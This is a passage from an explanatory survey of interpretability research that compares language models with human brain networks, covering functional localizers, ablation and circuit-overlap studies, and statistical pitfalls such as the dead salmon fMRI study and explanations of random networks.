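Lee and colleagues took their 12 symptoms from psychiatry and looked for features in the models to match them. Neuroscientists map the brain in a similar way, starting with a mental ability, such as understanding sentences, and looking for the areas that respond when people use it. Their results suggest that understanding language, solving hard problems and thinking about other people's minds depend on largely separate brain areas. Several groups have looked for similar divisions in language models and reached different conclusions.

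### Three networks in the brain

The *language network* is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left side. It responds strongly to sentences and much less to lists of made-up words, music or arithmetic. People with damage to these areas alone have serious trouble with language. But as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues note in *The LLM Language Network* (2025), they can largely still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what others are thinking. Evelina Fedorenko and her co-authors call the network a natural kind in their review, *The language network as a natural kind* (2024).

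The *multiple-demand network* covers frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain. It becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task involves space, words or numbers. The *theory-of-mind network* lies mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the brain's midline. It responds when people think about what someone believes or wants.

The exact location of these areas varies between people, so researchers run a functional localizer on each person. The localizer uses a different pair of conditions for each network.

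| Network | Target condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences | Lists of non-words |
| Multiple demand | Harder sums, such as 18 + 5 | Easier sums, such as 4 + 2 |
| Theory of mind | Stories about a false belief | Stories about an outdated photograph, map or text |

The last control is the most carefully designed. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game because of rain, and the game ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. In one control story, old books describe a country as prosperous, but a plague has since ruined its economy. Both stories require the reader to distinguish an outdated description from the current facts, but only the first requires thinking about someone's mind. Any processing that both conditions require equally, such as reading the words, cancels out in the comparison.

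Some neuroscientists dispute this account. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention critics who think it relies too heavily on selective fMRI responses, and others who doubt that one can separate the form of language from its use at all.

### A localizer for language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran these localizers on language models. For the language localizer, they used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 words long, that neuroscientists use with people. They recorded the output of every layer at the last token and treated each number in it as a unit. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers therefore has 131,072 units. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

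For each unit, they ran a Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations. A unit whose average is half a standard deviation higher for sentences gets a $t$ of about 5.5. The researchers called the units with the highest $t$ values, at most 1% of the total, the model's language network. In a model with 131,072 units, 1% is about 1,300.

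They then set these units to zero. Mistral 7B now continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they zeroed a random 1% of units instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing only 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units barely changed them. Scores for judging grammar and sentiment fell much more than scores on some tasks that require inference.

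A unit could pass the localizer just by responding to ordinary text and not to gibberish. To check, AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selected units' responses to other material. Like the human language network, the units responded most to new sentences, less to scrambled words and to grammatical sentences with made-up nouns and verbs, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code, which are ordinary text for a language model. So the units seem to respond selectively to sentences, although these results don't show what the units compute.

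The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but only when the regression used very few of the model's units. With 1% of the units, the size of the sets whose removal did the most damage, the selected units did not predict this activity significantly better than random ones.

The results for reasoning and social tasks were mixed. The researchers adapted the multiple-demand localizer by comparing 100 harder sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, to 100 easier ones, with numbers up to 20. If the selected units worked like the human network, removing them should harm performance most on the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark. That happened in three of ten models. The theory-of-mind localizer used ten stories of each kind. In four of ten models, removing the units it selected harmed answers about characters' beliefs more than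 removing random units did.

### Do localizers select the right units?

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning and social tests with 11 language models and five models that also process images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters, so small model size alone could no longer explain the failures in the earlier study. Two of the original study's four authors took part. In addition to random units, the group used the units with the lowest activation as a second control.

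Removing the selected units did not lower accuracy significantly more than both controls did on any benchmark. On the mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units lowered accuracy more than removing the selected ones. The localizers also did not separate the two abilities. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer lowered accuracy more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

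One likely reason is that every model has a top 1% of units, even if none of them is selective. With ten stories of each kind and no real difference between them, about 1% of the units would still have a $t$ above 2.55 by chance. In a model with 131,072 units, that is enough to make up a theory-of-mind network of 1,300 units. Jamaa and colleagues recommend more varied stimuli, for example combining two localizers and keeping only the units that both select.

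The surprising effect of ablating the least active units could be an artifact of setting them to zero. Residual stream values can be negative, so a unit with the lowest activation may usually have a value far below zero, in which case setting it to zero is a large change.

Hanna and colleagues think a similar problem could explain even the language result. A few *outlier* units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. If the localizer selected some of these units, zeroing them would produce gibberish whether or not they were involved in language. Zeroing random units is a weak control for this, because a random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including any particular outlier.

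They argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select outliers because their values are so large. That isn't quite true of a t-test, which divides the difference by the unit's variability. If a unit's activations were all 20 times larger, its $t$ would stay the same. Outliers could still be selected for other reasons, and zeroing them would be just as destructive. Mean ablation would be a better test of the original claim.

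### Do language tasks share a circuit?

Hanna and colleagues instead compared the circuits that models use for different tasks. They started with the distinction between formal competence in the rules of language and functional competence such as reasoning. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) proposes identifying formal competence with the computations of the human language network. If language models had an equivalent network, the circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from those for functional tasks.

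The five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and forming the plural of a made-up noun. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and keeping track of which object is in which box. The researchers studied five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from a contrasting input.

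The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks and 11% between a formal and a functional task. The circuit for subject-verb agreement thus shared little more with the circuits for other grammatical tasks than with the circuit for recalling capitals. Circuits overlapped more when their tasks closely resembled each other, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which had an overlap of 43%.

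All circuits included every MLP. The connections common to all tasks ran mostly between MLPs and were spread over the whole depth of the model. Removing these shared connections from the comparison reduced the median overlap only from 11% to 10%, so they weren't masking a separate language network.

The results changed when the researchers measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which is how much of its performance on one task a model keeps when it runs only another task's circuit. The median was 11% between two formal tasks and 14% between two functional ones, but only 1% and 5% between the two groups. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group. The grouping was the same whether they built circuits from whole components or from single entries in the components' outputs.

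These measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits that share only a few connections could still partly perform each other's tasks if those connections were the important ones. But even the higher figures are low. A circuit that preserves 85% of the performance on its own task and 11% on a related one is mostly specific to its own task, not part of a general system for language.

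Linguistic phenomena within a narrower category may share more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied a localizer approach to grammar and found this overlap among types of agreement. A model could therefore have units for agreement in general without having a single network for all of grammar and word meaning. In the human language network, by contrast, the same areas respond to grammar and to the meanings of words.

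### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for specialised networks. The MIT group, which includes Fedorenko, tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks involved language, 20 involved formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine involved physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats), and nine involved social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). The researchers expected each domain to match a different human brain network, with physical reasoning matching the one that responds when people think about how objects behave.

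Every task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed slightly but had different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model answered both inputs correctly. They then tried to identify the MLP neurons responsible for the difference between the two answers.

Activation patching could answer this one neuron at a time. But Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million MLP neurons, and each would need a separate run for every pair. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the neurons at once. The score for neuron $i$ is

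$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where the two $z_i$ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer. The derivative is the rate at which $L$ changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and the derivative is 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If nothing downstream used the neuron, the derivative and the score would be zero, however well the neuron distinguished singular from plural.

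The method needs only a forward run on each input and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, which gives the derivatives for every neuron. However, it assumes the effect is linear. If a later neuron responds only above some threshold, the derivative below that threshold is zero, and the score misses an effect that a full replacement would reveal.

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Using the same overlap measure as Hanna and colleagues, they found an average overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 neurons and two in different domains about 117, while two random sets would share about two. So the domains are clearly distinct, but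 tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than expected by chance.

When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, without using the labels, the groups closely matched the four domains. The agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The neurons for different domains mostly lay in the same middle and late layers, so the networks weren't separate regions of the model. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

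Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also ran ablations. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and gave those neurons the values they would have on that second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. (Averaging each model's own results gives 23.5 and 2.7.)

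| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

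The headline figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for a network specialised for social tasks. Its ablation effect wasn't statistically significant, and ablating neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating neurons from other social tasks did.

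This kind of ablation also supplies a value that points to the wrong answer, in addition to removing the neuron's contribution. In the one model where the researchers tried mean ablation, the average drop within the ablated domain was 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning and about 2 for each of the other two. Drops outside the ablated domain were 0.6 points. The separation between domains remains, but the damage from losing these neurons is small compared with what brain damage can do to a person's language.

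### Do the tasks just look alike?

The neurons may group the tasks by topic rather than by the reasoning they require, since physical tasks mention objects and materials and social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on reasoning tasks. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 scored lower because it tended to choose the same answer for both versions.

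In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Most of this difference came from the language tasks, and without them the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Since GPT-2 represents the meanings of words, the researchers conclude that the finer divisions appear only in a model that can solve the problems.

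They also measured directly how similar the prompts were, using word counts, two kinds of ready-made vectors for words or sentences, and one model's own input vectors. Grouping tasks by these measures matched the four domains much less closely (scores of 0.04 to 0.39) than grouping them by neurons (0.78). Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure, but the effect was much smaller when they controlled for the sentence vectors (0.14) than for the others (0.38 to 0.47). Similarity of meaning may therefore explain a fair part of the pattern, though not all of it.

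These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The researchers computed the scores at the last token before the answer, where neurons that favour a certain kind of answer matter most. Arithmetic problems and many of the code problems have numbers as answers, so a neuron that raises the scores of number tokens could count as shared by both. The GPT-2 results don't rule this out, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions has few neurons that drive a difference between them. But arithmetic problems in digits and in words used similar neurons, which suggests that the sharing goes beyond the form of the answer. A stronger test would put problems from all four domains in the same format, such as yes-or-no questions.

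### Why the two studies disagree

Hanna and colleagues found little sign of a language network when they measured overlap. Han and colleagues found clear signs of one, in a study that differed from Hanna's in almost every respect.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Training | Text prediction only | Further training to follow instructions |
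| Tasks | Five formal, five functional | Eight language, 38 reasoning |
| Main unit | Connections between attention heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
| Selection | Enough to preserve 85% of performance | The top 0.1% in favour of the right answer |
| Overlap between language tasks | 15% (median) | 9.9% (mean) |
| Overlap of language tasks with others | 11% (median) | 1.0% (mean) |

Language tasks overlap slightly less with each other in the study that found a language network. The disagreement comes from the last row, where the larger models' language neurons barely overlap with the neurons for other tasks.

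Much of this disagreement could be due to how many units the researchers selected. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 15% and 11% in the circuit study. A circuit that preserves most of the model's performance has to include the many components that contribute a little to every task, and these reduce the gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap. Selecting only the strongest neurons leaves these components out. The two results can therefore both be correct, because the most important neurons for a task may be specialised while most of the other components it uses are shared.

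The type of unit probably matters too. The smaller units in the circuit study were entries in the components' outputs. Arora and colleagues needed far more of these entries than hidden neurons to make a circuit, and specialisation of hidden neurons would be easy to miss in the outputs, where many neurons write to the same entries.

The choice of tasks may also matter. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and a fourth tests whether a verb agrees with its subject. If different types of agreement use the same units, that alone would produce some overlap. Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that had less in common.

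Model size is the hardest difference to assess. Specialisation might develop as models become more capable, but Han and colleagues tested no models between 124 million and 24 billion parameters, the range that includes all five models in the circuit study. Running the neuron analysis on those five would show whether size or method explains the studies' different results.

The studies' results agree more when they measure effects on performance. In both, the parts of a model that matter for one language task matter more for other language tasks than for reasoning. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, though, because the methods test different things. Cross-task faithfulness tests whether one task's circuit is sufficient for another task, so the circuit must contain nearly every part the other task needs. The ablation tests whether interfering with one task's neurons harms another task,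 which can happen even if the two share only one part.

### What a shared network would have to share

Even if the neurons for language tasks form a distinct group, they may not do what the human language network does. Han and colleagues scored neurons using pairs of inputs that require almost the same processing to read. A neuron that helps the model read both inputs equally well has the same activation on each, so its score is zero. The language neurons they found are therefore mainly those involved in choosing between forms such as "stand" and "stands", which makes it less surprising that removing them leaves arithmetic intact. The localizer used by AlKhamissi and colleagues instead compared sentences with nonsense, and models without the units it selected could no longer understand questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that this differs from the brain, where other abilities can survive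 the loss of language.

Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. It wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when they did the same to the top physical-reasoning neurons. They call this a double dissociation. But the model without its language neurons must still have understood a question in English, which a person with severe damage to the language network might not.

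The label "formal reasoning" describes only part of what the corresponding human network does. The multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of difficulty, so hard spatial problems should engage it, just as hard sums do. Han and colleagues didn't compare hard and easy problems within a domain, so they haven't shown that the formal-reasoning neurons respond to difficulty. They acknowledge that many of their tasks lack brain-scan data, and that the link to a human network is a hypothesis for those tasks.

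Tasks with the same label can also use different mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues compared simple arithmetic with completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. Both tasks involve numbers, but their circuits in Llama 3 8B didn't overlap especially much. Tasks that share neurons may also compute different things, since two different calculations could use the same neurons to produce the final number. Showing that two tasks share a computation would require finding out what the shared neurons receive and what later components do with their output, as Yao and colleagues did for a single grammatical rule.

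Researchers who claim that some units are specialised therefore need to specify which of three things they mean: the units respond more to one kind of material, removing them harms one kind of task most, or they are enough to perform that kind of task. The localizer established the first for language. Han and colleagues provide good evidence of the second for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. Nobody has established the third for a whole domain, and the low cross-task faithfulness in the circuit study is evidence against it, at least in smaller models.

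Some neuroscientists think the brain has specialised areas because keeping most nerve cells quiet saves energy. Han and colleagues argue that saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation if specialised groups also develop in language models, since nothing in a model's training penalises active neurons. They suggest that brains and language models both keep different computations apart so that these don't interfere with each other during processing or learning.

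The argument about energy is sound, but the resemblance could also come from the training text. Language models learn from text that people wrote, in which code, arithmetic and gossip mostly appear in different places and use different words, so a network could develop separate neurons for them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training models on text that mixes the domains to different degrees and checking whether the separation changes.

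To test the comparison with the brain directly, Han and colleagues propose using neuron overlap in a model to predict which human network a new task will engage, then checking the prediction with fMRI. The most informative tasks would be those where the neuron overlap and the task's label suggest different networks, such as a problem about people's motives that a model solves mainly with its formal-reasoning neurons.

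## How can a real finding be told from an artefact?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They looked for voxels with a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest. They used a significance level of 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes one time in a thousand. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

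About eight voxels should pass at that level by chance. Neighbouring voxels have similar noise, especially after the usual smoothing, so false positives tend to cluster and look like an active brain area. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a researcher tests 600 units for a difference between true and false statements, at the usual 5% significance level, and none really distinguishes the two. About 600 × 0.05 = 30 units will pass anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is $0.95^{600}$, or about one in 23 trillion. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00008 here, and keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. A milder correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the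 expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out that the dead salmon study's message was only to correct for multiple tests. People often cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable, and Taylor and colleagues partly blame the study's famous image, which shows only the uncorrected result. It is unclear how quickly researchers began correcting. Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) puts the share of fMRI papers without correction at 25–40% in 2009 and 10% in 2012, while *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count of 41% for 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

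### Explanations of random networks

Interpretability researchers can also get a result from a network that has learned nothing, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't always remove it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave BERT random parameters and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several principal components of the activations correlated with a sentence's sentiment (positive or negative). A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

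Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, the random network's activations do contain information about the review. Random layers scramble the vectors for "awful" and "superb", but the two words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's result is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to represent sentiment. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this kind of decoding to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. This might be possible with good enough equipment, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

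Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for other methods. In one study, sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random parameters. This may have the same cause as the BERT result, since every token still has its own vector and an autoencoder can find features for particular tokens. In another study, exhaustive searches of small networks found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when the networks were random.

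Artefacts are most surprising in *causal abstraction*, because it relies on interventions. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "the subject is plural", and looks for a mapping between those variables and the network's activations. The researcher then tests the mapping with activation patching, checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. According to Méloux and colleagues, a 2025 proof shows that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Part of the problem is that a flexible enough mapping can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't implement it.

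### Four ways an explanation can go wrong

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that should give the same answers as the network. The researcher chooses a set of questions, such as "what does the network output if this head is removed?", and a set of candidate explanations. The error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

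where $D$ measures the disagreement on one question and $\mathbb{E}_q$ averages over the questions. The explanation is *identifiable* if only one candidate has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter for the purpose. The revised version of the paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which the formula makes easy to separate.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
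| Estimation error | The data are too few or too noisy to measure $L$ well | Sixteen voxels in a dead salmon pass a test by chance |
| Misspecification | Even the best candidate has a high $L$ | A researcher looks for one direction that orders the days of the week, but the model stores them on a circle |
| Non-identifiability | Several candidates share the lowest $L$ | Two heads carry the subject's number, and a circuit with either one works |
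| Mismatch between measure and claim | $L$ is low, but for a different question from the one the claim is about | A probe reads sentiment from random BERT, and the researcher concludes that BERT learned it |

Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the root cause of most of the field's problems. This explains the incompatible circuits well, but it fits their own opening demonstration less well, because the probe's result there is correct and the error is in what people conclude from it.

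### Two pathways to the same output

Non-identifiability can come from the evidence or from the network. In *underspecification*, the evidence is too weak to distinguish between explanations. For example, the probe for plural subjects may only be detecting a final "s", and testing it on sentences with "children" and "bus" would show whether it is. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, so repeating the same experiment on more inputs won't single one out.

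Méloux and colleagues illustrate overdetermination with a network of two internal units. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Input | Intact output | $A$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input to the output. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for a circuit that works when everything else is off would find three: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, because they are interchangeable and no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

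A different intervention distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. Adding tests can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that predict every result correctly.

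With two units, the interventions to try are obvious. In a language model, a backup head may become active only when another head fails, and only on some inputs, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding such interventions is an open problem.

Some interpretability researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm and their job is to find it, regardless of the statistics of competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that these researchers need identifiability more than anyone, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm if their evidence fits several.

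### A microprocessor as a test animal

These arguments would be easier to judge if researchers could check a method's answer against the truth. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this by testing neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, down to what each of its 3,510 transistors does. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three video games, treated each game as a behaviour, and analysed the transistors as if they were nerve cells.

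| Method | What it found | What was already known |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | Transistors perform general functions, such as addition |
| Tuning curves | Transistors whose activity follows the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
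| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Inferring influence from the order of events (*Granger causality*) | In one game, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers | The accumulator does influence them |
| Reducing the activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

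For the lesion test, they forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game drew its first frame. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games, and 186 for only one. No part of the chip is designed for Donkey Kong, one of the three games, so it would be a mistake to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The game needs certain basic operations while it starts up, and another game may not need them until later or may manage without them. The lesion results accurately showed which transistors each game depends on to start, but not what those transistors do.

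Having full access to the system didn't prevent the mistake. Jonas and Kording could read and change anything in the simulated chip, just as researchers can in an open language model. But they removed only one transistor at a time, and they ran the games only through startup because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play them. They write that removing transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one mathematical operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

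Language model researchers can do both of these things, as Yao and colleagues did when they studied verb agreement. The lesson from the chip applies much more strongly to studies that remove some units and measure the damage on a broad benchmark. A mathematics benchmark requires reading, recall, calculation and formatting an answer, so it is more like a video game than a single addition. Neurons whose removal lowers the score could be involved in any of these steps.

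Jonas and Kording also knew how the microprocessor worked, whereas language model researchers can't look up a model's design to find out whether a group of "physics neurons" is the equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor.

### When the visible feature isn't the important one

Many methods start with whatever varies most in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead even when the data are perfect. It describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input. The easy question depends on a simple linear feature, and the hard one on a highly nonlinear feature. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only about 5%.

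The first few principal components showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Someone who looked at them would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature, although computing the hard one is half of its task. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was misleading too. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained on only the easy question and very different from one trained on only the hard question. Even networks trained on the same hard question didn't look much alike.

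Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. The other part is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, suppose two networks each have two hidden units and must compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The first network has one unit for "only the left input is on" and another for "only the right input is on", and adds their outputs. The second has one unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", and subtracts the output of the "both" unit from that of the "at least one" unit.

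| Inputs | First network's units | Second network's units | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| left on | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |
| right on | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| both on | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no |

The first network has identical activations for "neither" and "both", and its furthest pair is "left" and "right". The second network has the reverse. If we rank the six pairs of inputs by distance in each network, the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, even though the two networks always give the same answer.

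When researchers compare models with brains, they often estimate the noise ceiling from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people's brains encode the same difficult feature in incompatible ways, that feature counts as noise, and a model can reach the ceiling without encoding it.

Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that used it could carry out any calculation while its internal states looked meaningless to anyone without the key. The technique is too slow for most practical purposes, so trained networks probably don't do anything so extreme, but it shows that a system can compute without readable representations.

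Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually intervene on features that they found with methods like these. If they edit the easy feature and the output changes as expected, they confirm that the network uses it but learn nothing about the hard feature, which they never looked for. The examples come from small networks with artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. They advise describing the model's behaviour as completely as possible and then checking whether the known features account for all of it. In the small network, this check would soon show that the easy feature explains only one of the two answers.

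### What each check can catch

The obvious check against explaining a random network is to run the same analysis on one. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a test. If a probe has accuracy $T$ on the trained model and accuracies $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ copies with random parameters, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing many layers makes a false positive more likely, as testing many voxels did in the dead salmon study. If a researcher tests all 12 layers of the standard BERT and divides the 5% threshold by 12 to correct for this, they need at least 239 random copies for any layer to pass.

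The test was applied to three earlier kinds of finding, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did have a larger lead over the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

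The third finding was that a probe can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. In Pythia-160m, a smaller model in the same family as Pythia-1b, the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers ended with a clearly higher figure than the random ones. So the trained layers contribute some of the location information the probe uses, but most of it was already in the word vectors before the first layer.

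A random-weight null catches the common mistake of crediting training with structure that comes from the input or the architecture. It also guards against chance results. It can't show that the model uses the information or help researchers choose between two circuits that both beat it.

Other null models test narrower claims. A partly trained model already has the general statistics of text but can't yet do the task, so it can show whether a structure appears along with the ability. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 in a similar way. But anything else the model learns at the same time could also explain the structure. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserves all distances and linearly readable information but mixes the units. If a localizer finds equally selective "units" after the rotation, the original units weren't special. This control is useless for RSA, which gives the same result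 before and after the rotation.

Testing an explanation with interventions that weren't used to find it is a better defence against non-identifiability. In the two-pathway network, a researcher who finds a circuit by switching units off can test it by switching them on. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they used their account of line breaking to predict that "@@" would disrupt it. A successful prediction also makes estimation error unlikely, because a chance result shouldn't survive a new test. But researchers still can't choose between explanations that agree on every intervention anyone has tried, and a feature that nobody suspects will go undetected.

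Testing a method on systems with known mechanisms is the best way to find out whether its assumptions are wrong, because the researcher can see what the method misses. Jonas and Kording ask how we can expect a method to work on the brain if it doesn't work on a simple processor. Failing such a test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is for it, because a small network or a chip may be easier to analyse than a language model in ways that affect whether the method works.

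Researchers can also state their uncertainty, for instance by repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the result changes. Hard cut-offs hide this uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues reanalysed a brain study with 47 participants and found that leaving out one participant could reduce the number of significant clusters by 25% or increase it by 18%. The full maps, which also showed the weaker effects, hardly changed. A cut-off could likewise make two lists of a model's most important neurons differ even if the underlying scores nearly agree, so it makes sense to publish the scores along with the list.

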